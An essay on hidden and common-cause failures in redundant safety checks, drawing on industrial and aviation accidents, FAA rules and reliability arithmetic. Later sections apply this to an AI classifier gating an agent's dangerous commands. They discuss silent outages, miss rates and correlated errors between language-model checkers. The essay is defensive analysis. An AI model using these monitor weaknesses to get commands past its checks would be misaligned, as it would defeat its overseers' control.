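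The age of the wiring faults is uncertain. The blue pod was last refurbished in early 2007, and the CSB found no record of a wiring check from that time. It also found no record of a test of the yellow pod's valve, which the rig's own staff had probably rebuilt. Both the manufacturer's and Transocean's instructions called for powering the two coils together, a test that would have exposed the reversed wiring.

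Other tests could have missed the faults. If the crew had cut power and communications on deck and then lowered the hydraulic pressure, the blue pod would have responded correctly. But lowering the pressure first would have set off the emergency sequence too early and revealed the bad wiring. A nearly empty battery can show an almost normal voltage unless it is supplying current. Even the examiners misread the yellow pod's valve at first, because their test equipment powered both coils when they thought they had selected one.

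At the time, no US rule required crews to test the deadman system, or even required a rig of this type to have one. Crews tested the blind shear ram every week, but they could satisfy the rules by closing it at low pressure. The deadman system used a separate high-pressure circuit. The CSB cites a 2003 warning, in a study for the US offshore regulator, that deadman systems had almost no diagnostics. A crew would first learn of a dead battery or a broken sensor when the system did not respond in an emergency.

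### Rasmussen's drift and Reason's latent conditions

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied safety in nuclear and other industrial plants, argued that layers of protection tend to decay. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described people as working within three limits: the organisation must not go bankrupt, the workload must remain bearable, and the work must not cause an accident. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to reduce their effort, and both tendencies push the work towards the accident limit.

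When there is only one check, someone who takes a shortcut too far may get an early sign of it. Defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection against the same accident, removes that sign because skipping one layer has no visible effect. Each person's shortcut is safe only if the other layers are intact, and the person taking it usually cannot see whether they are. Rasmussen concluded in the 1980s that reducing how long hidden errors last would improve safety more than making them rarer.

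In *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason focused on where hidden weaknesses come from. He distinguished active failures from what he came to call latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes by front-line workers such as pilots and operators, and they take effect quickly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators create, often years earlier, and they have no effect until they combine with a mistake or some local event. The term is broader than "latent failure". At Buncefield, the disabled switch was a latent failure, and the purchasing process that delivered it without explaining its padlock was a latent condition. Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up.

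Rasmussen's account fits the gauge at Buncefield well. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days, and they had come to rely on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling. The role of cost pressure is less clear. The judge who sentenced the companies said that cost cutting as such was not a major feature of the prosecution's case, and pointed to slackness, inefficiency and complacency. Drift also doesn't explain the missing padlock, since the contractor left it off from the start. The 777's software error had also been present since the first version, although another function suppressed its effect for a time.

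A workaround on the Deepwater Horizon is a better example of Rasmussen's mechanism. For most of the drilling, the crew used a drillpipe that the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. Transocean worked around this by cutting the pipe with a different ram first and then closing the blind shear ram on the empty hole. A driller could do that from the control panel, but the deadman system could not, so a reasonable local fix disabled a layer that the driller was not using. The pipe in the preventer on 20 April was narrower, and the workaround played no part in the disaster.

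Reason's account fits all three cases partly because it is so broad. Investigators can find earlier decisions that contributed to any accident, but the theory does not tell a designer beforehand which decisions will matter. The yellow pod also does not fit Reason's image of holes in slices of Swiss cheese, because closing one hole, by replacing the weak battery, would have made the deadman system less likely to work. Someone who repairs known faults one at a time therefore needs to test the whole function after each repair.

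### Tolerating the first failure

An engineer could reply that the 777's unit worked as Boeing designed it to, since it gave the aircraft usable data for four years after losing an accelerometer in 2001. Grounding the aircraft at every first failure would mean canceling many flights for little benefit, and every replacement gives a mechanic another chance to make a mistake. On this view, redundancy is meant to tolerate a first failure, and the fault lies in not reporting it.

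During the 777 upset, the flight computers compared the faulty unit's acceleration values with those from a separate backup unit. This comparison limited the false values and made the first pitch-up less severe. Boeing had concluded from its analysis during development that such false outputs could not occur and that the comparison was unnecessary, but kept it anyway. Airlines had been allowed to dispatch a 777 with the backup unit out of service, but eight days after the upset, Boeing recommended that they stop.

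A system can have spares without masking failures, but reporting the first failure is not enough. The 777 did report its first failure, but the message was too vague to show the later ones and gave no deadline for a repair. The longer a first failure goes unrepaired, the more likely it is that a second will follow. American aviation rules single out hidden failures that leave an aircraft one further failure from disaster. If the airline had replaced the unit soon after June 2001, the failure of a single accelerometer in the new one would not have caused the upset, even with the software error still in place.

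### Announcing each lost layer

A single indicator for a group of checks hides some failures, whether it signals protection or a fault. A "protected" light stays on until the last check fails. A "fault" light comes on at the first failure and cannot change at the second, which is how the 777's maintenance message worked. If each part has its own signal, a mechanic can see which parts have failed, when they failed, and how many of the same kind still work, and fixing one part does not clear the warning for another.

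Separate signals can go to the people who maintain the equipment, with a message to the crew only when the crew has something to do. Boeing had good reason to spare pilots the details of a fault that required nothing from them, because more signals would have given them more to read.

Each signal also has to come from the layer itself, because a good overall result can hide several failures. If the Deepwater Horizon's crew had triggered the deadman system on the seabed shortly before the blowout, with the pipe out of the way, the ram would probably have closed. The crew would have recorded a pass even though the blue pod was dead, the yellow pod's valve was miswired and one of the yellow pod's batteries was failing. To find all three faults, they would have needed to test each pod alone, power the valve's coils separately and together, and measure each battery while it was supplying current.

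## The arithmetic of hidden failures and test intervals

The risk from a hidden failure depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, an article on an engineer's personal website, illustrates this with a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and each time leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If the fault lasts 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If it lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000, and the risk is a thousand times as great. Once equipment is in place, its owner usually has more control over how long a fault lasts than over how often it occurs, because the owner decides how often to test.

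### One check

The invented fuel tank has a float switch that closes the filling valve if an operator forgets to stop the pump. Suppose the switch develops dangerous hidden failures at a constant rate λ of 0.000001 per hour, or about once in 114 years. A technician tests it every T hours, where T is 8,760, or one year. We assume that the test reveals every such failure and that the technician repairs the switch immediately.

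Right after a test, the chance that the switch is dead is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line and reaches λT, or 0.00876, just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044

This is the switch's average probability of failure on demand. If a demand comes at a random moment, there is about a 1 in 230 chance that the switch has failed. If fuel reaches the float once in ten years, the tank will overflow about once in 2,300 years.

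By this formula, testing twice as often halves the risk, but the formula leaves out the time the switch is out of service during tests. If the technician has to disconnect the switch for two hours per test while filling continues, it is out of service for a fraction 2/T of the time. The sum λT/2 + 2/T is lowest when T is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, and testing more often than that makes the switch less dependable.

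A mistake during the test can disable a switch for more of the time than ordinary failures do. At Buncefield, technicians could leave the high-level switch disabled after a successful test. If this happened after one test in fifty, and nobody corrected it until the next test, the switch would be disabled 2% of the time however often technicians tested it. That is more than four times the 0.44% from ordinary failures.

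### Two checks, and two out of three

Suppose the plant adds a second switch of the same reliability, and either switch can close the valve. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are dead t hours after a joint test is (λt)². The average of t² between 0 and T is T²/3, so the average probability of failure on demand is:

(λT)²/3 = 0.00876² ÷ 3 = 0.000026

Squaring the single switch's 0.0044 gives 0.000019, which is too low by a quarter, because the two switches age together between tests and are most likely to be dead in the same months. As an example with round numbers, suppose each switch has a 0.2% chance of being dead in the first half of the year and a 0.6% chance in the second. The average is 0.4%, and its square is 16 in a million. But the chance that both are dead is 4 in a million in the first half and 36 in a million in the second, which averages 20 in a million.

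Redundancy also makes the test interval more important. If the plant tests every two years instead of every year, the risk doubles with one switch and quadruples with two.

With a demand every ten years, a failure probability of 0.000026 implies one overflow in about 390,000 years, but that figure should not be taken literally. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) warn in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. They use such results to compare designs and follow trends, not as true values. The weakest assumption here is that the two switches fail independently, since one shared cause could disable both.

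A second switch also causes more false trips, because either switch can stop the filling by mistake. If each switch gives a false signal once in ten years, the pair will stop the filling by mistake once in five years. The designer could require both switches to agree before the valve closes, but then one dead switch would defeat the protection. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the valve closes when any two of three switches signal "high". This arrangement fails if any two switches are dead. There are three such pairs, so its average probability of failure on demand is three times that of the simple pair, or (λT)².

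| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Value with yearly tests | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | λT/2 | 0.0044 | Once in 10 years |
| Two switches, either closes the valve | (λT)²/3 | 0.000026 | Once in 5 years |
| Two switches, both must agree | λT | 0.0088 | Once in about 18,000 years |
| Three switches, any two close the valve | (λT)² | 0.000077 | Once in about 6,000 years |

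The false-trip figures in the last two rows assume that staff notice and repair a false signal within a day and that the switches do not share a cause of false signals. Like the 390,000 years, these figures should not be taken literally, but the comparison holds. The third switch reduces false trips but somewhat raises the chance of failure on demand.

That can still be a good trade for safety, because false trips give staff a reason to bypass a check. If operators bypass the simple pair for one day a year while they fill the tank, they add 1/365, or 0.0027, to its average, about a hundred times the 0.000026 that the formula gives without any bypass.

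### Tests at different times

The technician can reduce the risk without doing more tests by testing one switch in January and the other in July. Whenever one switch is close to a year from its last test, the other is only six months from its own. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024) works out how to calculate the effect for any number of checks. (The association is an industry group named after the main international standard for electronic safety systems.)

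For two switches, the calculation needs to cover only half a year, because the pattern then repeats with the switches' roles exchanged. At t hours after one switch's test, the chance that it is dead is λt, and the chance that the other is dead is λ(t + T/2). The average of their product over the half-year is 5(λT)²/24, or 0.000016 in the example, which is 37% lower than with joint tests. The highest chance that both are dead falls by a larger proportion, from 0.000077 just before a joint test to 0.000038. If the plant has three switches with two-out-of-three voting and tests one every four months, the average falls from 0.000077 to 0.000051.

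The 61508 Association describes the benefits for larger arrangements as considerable "on paper", and the caution is fair because the formula again assumes independent failures. But staggering also has practical advantages that the formula omits. If both switches fail from the same cause, a test of either one will reveal the problem within six months, provided that the technician then examines the other. Also, a technician who repeats the same mistake on every switch tested that day will affect only one of the two.

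### Failures that the test does not reveal

These figures apply only if a test reveals every failure. Suppose the technician tests the float switch by pressing a button that imitates its signal. This checks the wiring, the controller and the valve, but it cannot reveal a jammed float. If the test reveals 70% of dangerous failures, the other 30% can accumulate from installation until someone replaces the equipment or a demand exposes them.

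The 61508 Association calls these residual failures and counts them over the "mission time", the whole period for which the equipment serves. With 15 years of service, or 131,400 hours, the average for a single switch becomes:

0.7 × λ × 8,760 ÷ 2 + 0.3 × λ × 131,400 ÷ 2 = 0.0031 + 0.0197 = 0.023

The switch is thus about five times as likely to fail on demand as estimated from the yearly test, mostly because of failures that no test will detect. That figure is an average, and the risk rises over the switch's life. In its last months of service, the chance that the switch has failed is more than 4%, even though it has passed every test.

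When a test misses a kind of failure, repeating the test more often helps less than replacing the part sooner or making the test more thorough. Testing every six months instead of every year would lower the average only from 0.023 to 0.021. Replacing the switch halfway through its service life would lower it to 0.013. Raising the share of failures that the test reveals from 70% to 90%, for example by lifting the float instead of pressing the button, would lower it to about 0.011.

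The effect is proportionally larger for a pair of switches, because the 30% of failures that tests miss can build up in both switches for the full 15 years. When both are tested together every year, the pair's average probability of failure rises from 0.000026 to roughly 0.00065, about 25 times as high.

The 70% is an assumption in this example, and an owner would struggle to verify such a figure because the test does not reveal the other 30% of failures. The owner could estimate it by dismantling old equipment that has passed its final test and looking for faults the test missed.

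A switch is out of service for much less time if an alert reports each failure immediately, because the outage then depends on the repair time instead of the test interval. If every failure of a single switch raised an alert and someone repaired it within 24 hours, the switch would be out of service for λ × 24, or 0.000024, of the time. That is slightly better than two independent switches with yearly tests. A monitor that detects every failure is unrealistic, but one that detects 90% would still cut the single switch's 0.0044 to about 0.0005.

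### The aviation rule of 2024

The FAA built similar reasoning into § 25.1309, its rule for transport aircraft systems, in a version that took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule applies to manufacturers seeking design approval, and two of its paragraphs deal with failures that can stay hidden.

Paragraph (b)(4) covers every significant latent failure, meaning one that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate the failure as far as is practical or, if that is impractical, minimise how long it can stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the aircraft would meet the rule's limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions even with the failure present. In that calculation the hidden failure has a probability of 1, so testing for it does not improve the result.

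The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for significant latent failures that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many further failures it would take to cause an accident. The agency moved the limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply, so this paragraph of the rule contains no number. Another way to comply is to show that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight.

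Paragraph (b)(5) is stricter and does contain the number. It applies where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

- It is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults, for example by adding a monitor or another backup.
- Once any one hidden failure has happened, the average probability that further, active failures complete the catastrophe is "remote". The FAA's guidance puts this at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
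- The probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with a given active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

A separate paragraph requires every catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", or about 1 in a billion per flight hour, and forbids any single failure from causing one. A design that only just meets the two limits in (b)(5) would exceed that probability, because 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 is 1 in 100 million. If the probability of the hidden failure is 1 in 1,000, the remaining part may fail only about once in a million flight hours. If the remaining part fails once in 100,000 flight hours, the probability of the hidden failure must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

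The guidance calculates the probability of a hidden failure as its rate multiplied by the full exposure time (λT rather than λT/2). As MathPages explains, this is the chance that the failure is present on the last flight before the next check. The limit therefore applies to the most dangerous flight of the interval rather than the average one. A part with the float switch's failure rate could go 1,000 flight hours between checks, or four months for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. With the tank's yearly test, λT would reach 0.00876, nearly nine times the limit.

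A worked example in the guidance shows why a low overall probability is not enough for compliance. A hidden failure occurs at a rate of 0.000004 per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 0.004. The other failure needed for the catastrophe occurs once in 10 million hours. The chance of both on a flight of two and a half hours is about 1 in a billion, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure's probability exceeds the limit of 0.001. Checking every 250 hours would bring it within the limit.

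In another combination from the same example, mechanics check for the hidden failure every 10 hours, and its probability reaches only 0.00001. But the remaining part fails twice in 100,000 hours, which is too often for something that may be the aircraft's only protection. The limits thus stop a manufacturer from using one very reliable part to justify long gaps between checks of another, or frequent checks to justify an unreliable backup.

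### How required checks limit exposure

The calculation holds only if the airline carries out the check at the interval the manufacturer assumed. The FAA notes that its earlier rules did not require manufacturers to set mandatory inspections for significant latent failures, although they did so as industry practice. The new § 25.1309(e) requires manufacturers to set "certification maintenance requirements" where needed. These are scheduled tasks that form part of the aircraft's approval and appear among its airworthiness limitations. By contrast, the telex that McDonnell Douglas sent after the Detroit crash only recommended a test.

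A scheduled inspection is nevertheless the FAA's last choice. Its first choice, according to its guidance, is a monitor that reports the failure when it happens. Where that is impractical, it prefers an automatic test at power-up or a simple check by the pilots to maintenance at long intervals. The FAA also accepts that the limit of 1 in 1,000 may be impractical for some failures under (b)(4). If meeting it would require complicated work beside the runway, mechanics might make mistakes, and doing the work in a workshop at longer intervals may be safer. The two-hour test of the float switch involves the same compromise.

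The numbers depend on rough assumptions. According to the FAA's historical account, the limit of 1 in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such possible catastrophic conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The FAA says experience has since shown the results to be acceptable, but it does not treat a calculated 1 in a billion as sufficient evidence of safety.

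The agency also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics. The arithmetic is therefore of little use in assessing the combination that destroyed Northwest flight 255, a warning that did not work and a checklist that the crew did not use.

### Software does not wear out

A constant failure rate λ suits equipment in the middle of its life, after the early faults of new parts have disappeared and before wear sets in. The FAA's guidance specifies the rate from this period, when a working switch is about as likely to fail on one day as on any other.

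Software has no such period, because it does not corrode or jam. An AI check is most likely to stop working when someone changes the model, its prompt or the configuration around it, or when the load on it rises. A failure rate may be of little use in predicting such failures. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a single software change disabled an alert on most of the aircraft, and Boeing could not have predicted that from the number of hours its displays had run.

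The FAA does not try to. Its guidance classes mistakes in requirements, design and programming as errors rather than failures, though errors may cause failures. For systems too complex to test in every possible state, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the manufacturer follows a planned process to find and correct errors, with more rigor when the possible harm is greater. This is harder to apply to an AI classifier because nobody can write a complete list of the commands it should flag as dangerous, whereas an engineer can state exactly when the 737 MAX's alert should appear.

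Hauge and colleagues, whose method is common in the Norwegian oil industry, do include software and human failures in their calculations, which they think makes the results more realistic. This is reasonable for a plant that runs the same program for many years, because its past faults give some indication of future ones. It is less justified for a company that replaces its classifier's model every few months, because last year's failures happened to a different system.

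If changes to a system cause its failures, the timing of tests matters more than their number. Suppose a company changes its classifier twelve times a year, and each change has a 1% chance of silently disabling it. With one test a year, the classifier will be disabled for about 6% of the time on average. With a test on a fixed day each month, unrelated to the dates of the changes, the figure is about 0.5%. If the company instead runs each of the twelve tests an hour after a change, the figure falls to about 0.0014%.

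This favours tests after changes, but a company can't rely on them alone. An outside supplier may alter a model without telling its customers, a password may expire, or extra work alone may cause an overload. Tests at regular intervals can catch some of these faults. An overload that comes and goes is harder to find, because a test at three in the morning will pass even if the classifier times out every afternoon.

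Such a company can still use the aviation method's concept of exposure time, which has the same meaning whether or not failures arrive at a constant rate. It can also adopt the method's practice of assuming that a hidden failure has already happened and asking how much protection is left.

### Out of service or wrong

The formulas for the float switch treat a working switch as perfect. If fuel lifts the float and nothing has failed, the valve closes. A working AI classifier still lets some dangerous commands through, so its probability of failure on demand needs a second term:

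u + (1 − u)m

Here u is the share of time for which the classifier is out of service, and m is its miss rate when it works. The earlier estimate that the invented company would fail to stop about one dangerous command in four used this formula, with 10% for u and 17% for m. Now suppose that the classifier is out of service for 2% of the time, or about a week a year, and misses 11% of dangerous commands. The 2% is only an illustration, while the 11% is what Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier on plainly dangerous commands. The result is:

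0.02 + 0.98 × 0.11 = 0.128

The company would fail to stop 12.8% of dangerous commands, or about one in eight. If its agent issued ten such commands a year, the classifier would let one or two through.

The formula does not require a constant failure rate. The company can estimate u from its records by adding up the hours the classifier was out of service and dividing by the hours in the year. Four silent outages of 44 hours each would come to 2%. This estimate describes the past year, and it predicts the next one only if the company's changes and workload stay similar. It also omits any undiscovered outages.

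Only outages that let commands through count toward u, so it excludes an hour in which the forwarding program fails closed. It includes outages caused by a forgotten bypass or by a new tool that deletes volumes by a route the classifier does not cover, and u is 100% for commands on that route.

The share of time also works as a measure only if dangerous commands are equally likely at all hours. Overloads tend to happen when the agent is busiest. If the overloaded 2% of hours contain 10% of the dangerous commands, the company should use 10% for u, which raises the chance of a miss from 12.8% to about 20%.

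Separating the two terms shows which improvement would help more. An automatic test every few minutes could bring u close to zero, but the total would fall only from 12.8% to 11%. A classifier with half the miss rate would lower it to 7.4%. If the classifier were out of service a quarter of the time, finding the outages would help far more than improving the model.

The company's second check, the lock on volumes in use, is more like the float switch. If it works and its list of volumes is correct, it refuses every deletion of a live volume, so its m is near zero. Suppose it is also out of service 2% of the time. If the two checks fail independently, the probability that a dangerous command gets past both is 0.02 × 0.128, or about 0.26%.

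Suppose either the classifier or the lock has failed unnoticed. The lock alone lets 2% of the dangerous commands through, while the classifier alone lets 12.8% through, fifty times the rate when both work. The lock's failure is also harder to notice. If the company can test only one of them after every update, it should test the lock.

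## Why backup checks fail together

The estimate that 0.26% of dangerous commands would get past both the invented company's classifier and its lock assumes that the two checks fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. The figure of 390,000 years between overflows for a tank with two float switches also assumes this. But two checks usually share something that can disable both, such as a power supply, a technician or a mistaken idea held by their designers.

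### The beta-factor

Engineers often correct for this with the beta-factor model, which divides each switch's hidden failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable both switches at once. The rest strike each switch separately, at the lower rate (1 − β)λ. The shared failures behave like those of a single switch with a rate of βλ, because the second switch is no help against them. If a technician tests both switches together every T hours, the pair's average probability of failure on demand is:

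((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With a λ of 0.000001 per hour, yearly tests and a β of 5%, this gives:

0.000023 + 0.000219 = 0.00024

A single switch has a 0.0044 probability of failing when needed. Adding a second switch makes an overflow about 18 times less likely. If the switches are needed once every ten years, the tank would then overflow about once in 41,000 years. If the switches failed independently, the second would make an overflow about 170 times less likely.

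Shared causes account for only 5% of each switch's failures but 90% of the pair's, and this changes which improvements are worthwhile. Adding a third switch that could also close the valve alone would lower the risk only from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. Hauge and colleagues add a factor for each voting arrangement, since a real shared cause may spare one of the three. Testing every six months would halve the risk to 0.00012, whereas it would cut the risk to a quarter if failures were independent.

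Testing one switch in January and the other in July also gives about 0.00012 without any extra tests, provided that the technician examines both whenever one has failed. Keeping the joint yearly tests but lowering β from 5% to 2%, for example by running the two cables along different routes, would give 0.00011.

Engineers estimate β in two main ways. They can count how many failures in maintenance records had a cause that also disabled a neighbouring part, or they can score the installation against a checklist of features such as separate cables, different manufacturers and separate maintenance. The main international standard for electronic safety systems includes such a checklist, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

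Neither way of estimating β is precise. Suppose a company has found 40 failed switches in ten years, and a single event disabled two of them. Its estimate of β is 5%. Without that event the estimate would have been zero, and with a second such event, about 10%. As β rises from zero to 10%, the pair's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.000026 to about 0.00046. A checklist doesn't need a record of rare events, but its scores depend on engineers' judgement. An estimate from one plant may also be wrong for another, because β depends partly on how people install and maintain the switches.

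### The alarm that took its backup with it

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began on the Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy's control-room operators relied on a computer program to alert them when a line shut off or a measurement passed its limit. That afternoon the program stalled without any sign of trouble. The software's supplier told The Register (2004) that two processes had gained write access to the same data at the same time, and that the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

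| Time | What happened | What reached the control-room operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | The last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line shuts off and reconnects | No alarm, but a neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and its work passes to a backup server | Nothing, as the automatic page goes to the computer staff |
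| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 15:05 | A second high-voltage line touches a tree and shuts off | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the first server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Nothing |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and shuts off | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 shuts off for good | No alarm, but the neighbouring utility calls again at 15:45 |

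The backup server failed because the automatic transfer moved the alarm program to it in its stalled state. The backup would have been useful if the first server had suffered a hardware fault. After the restart at 15:08, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the computer staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. FirstEnergy also had no function in place to raise an alarm when the alarm program itself failed.

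The operators learned of the failure mainly from telephone calls. The neighbouring utility, which had its own instruments at the other end of the power line, called at 14:32 and 15:19. Both times, FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarm and concluded that they had no problem. The regional grid coordinator and two power plants also called. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". The neighbour's instruments were a working, independent check, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted its readings because their own alarms were silent.

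Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, since the operators would still have had to recognise the danger and cut off customers in time. The investigators' simulations suggest that cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the next important line. The regional coordinator also missed the line failure at 15:05, but this was a coincidence rather than a common-cause failure, because its monitoring tool had a separate fault and still treated the line as in service.

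A second copy of the same program can survive some failures that stop the first. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that copying a program copies its design faults, so both copies will fail if they meet the same demand in the same condition. But in records the paper cites from one make of fault-tolerant computer, a second copy coped with 82% of software failures, because many of the faults caused a failure only in a particular internal state that the second machine was not in. FirstEnergy's backup lost this advantage when it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. A backup that had started its own alarm program from scratch might have kept working.

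### Twenty-seven programs for one task

To avoid copying a fault, a company can have different people write the second program. N-version programming means running several separately written versions of a program side by side and comparing their answers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the idea, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

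Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, each had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and checked their answers against those of a heavily tested reference program.

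The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

By the same counts, two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 cases in a million on average. If a system fails only when both programs do, adding the second program makes a failure about 54 times less likely. If the programs failed independently, it would be well over a thousand times less likely. As with the float switches at a β of 5%, the backup helps, but far less than multiplying the separate failure probabilities would suggest.

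About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared teachers can't explain such overlaps, because the common faults Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. The most experienced programmer, who had worked on real-time systems at two national laboratories, also made several of the common mistakes.

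The experiment covered one small problem, the longest program had about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result extends to all software or that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it.

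### Why independent work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it, which is a measure of the input's difficulty. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this becomes:

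probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers work separately. For the same mathematical reason, the probability that two ageing float switches both fail is higher than the square of one switch's average failure probability, because the chance of failure varies from month to month.

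In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the square of the average failure rate was about 0.5 in a million, but the average pair of programs failed together 13 times in a million. On this model, variation in difficulty accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

The effect is large for checks that miss as much as an AI classifier does. Suppose one dangerous command in ten is difficult, perhaps because it looks like routine cleaning up, and a classifier misses 80% of these commands but only 10% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 17%. The company adds a second classifier that has the same rates on the same commands and otherwise errs at random. The chance that both miss a dangerous command is:

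0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.073

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. The true joint miss rate is two and a half times as high, and most of the joint misses are difficult commands.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programmers come from the same population and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the two versions use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative, and both versions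 fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The table applies this to the two classifiers. Each still misses 80% of the cases in a difficult tenth and 10% of the rest. Only the overlap between the two difficult tenths changes.

| Commands that the second classifier finds difficult | Chance that both miss a dangerous command |
|---|---|
| The same tenth as the first | 7.3% |
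| A tenth unrelated to the first | 2.9% |
| A completely different tenth | 2.4% |

In practice, it is hard to know whether two methods differ enough to avoid failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many shared failures. Writing the second check in a different programming language or office is therefore probably not enough. It is safer to have the second check look at something else. For example, an aircraft can carry speed or altitude instruments that work on different physical principles. For the invented company, this favours the lock over a second classifier. The classifier judges whether a command looks dangerous, so it can miss a dangerous command that looks routine. The lock only looks up whether anything is using the volume, regardless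 of how the command looks.

Separation also has drawbacks. Airbus used separately written software in the flight controls of several aircraft types, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing did so because keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise end up in every version. The published evidence doesn't show which company was right. Systems in service that use separately written versions have had no reported catastrophe caused by a software design fault, but Littlewood and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since a single well-made version might have done as well.

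Debugging can also make two checks more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If the company tunes both classifiers on the same set of dangerous commands, each will improve, but a larger share of their remaining misses may overlap.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

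Many companies have one language model check another's work, and they may choose models from different makers in the hope that the models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on public records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

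One set of records covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The other set covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. In that set, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

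After adjustment for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies by only about 7 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2 in the smaller one. Most of the agreement therefore remains when a company buys its second model elsewhere. Accurate models also agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, even when they came from different makers. Replacing both models with better ones should reduce the number of errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

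A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports a still higher figure. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

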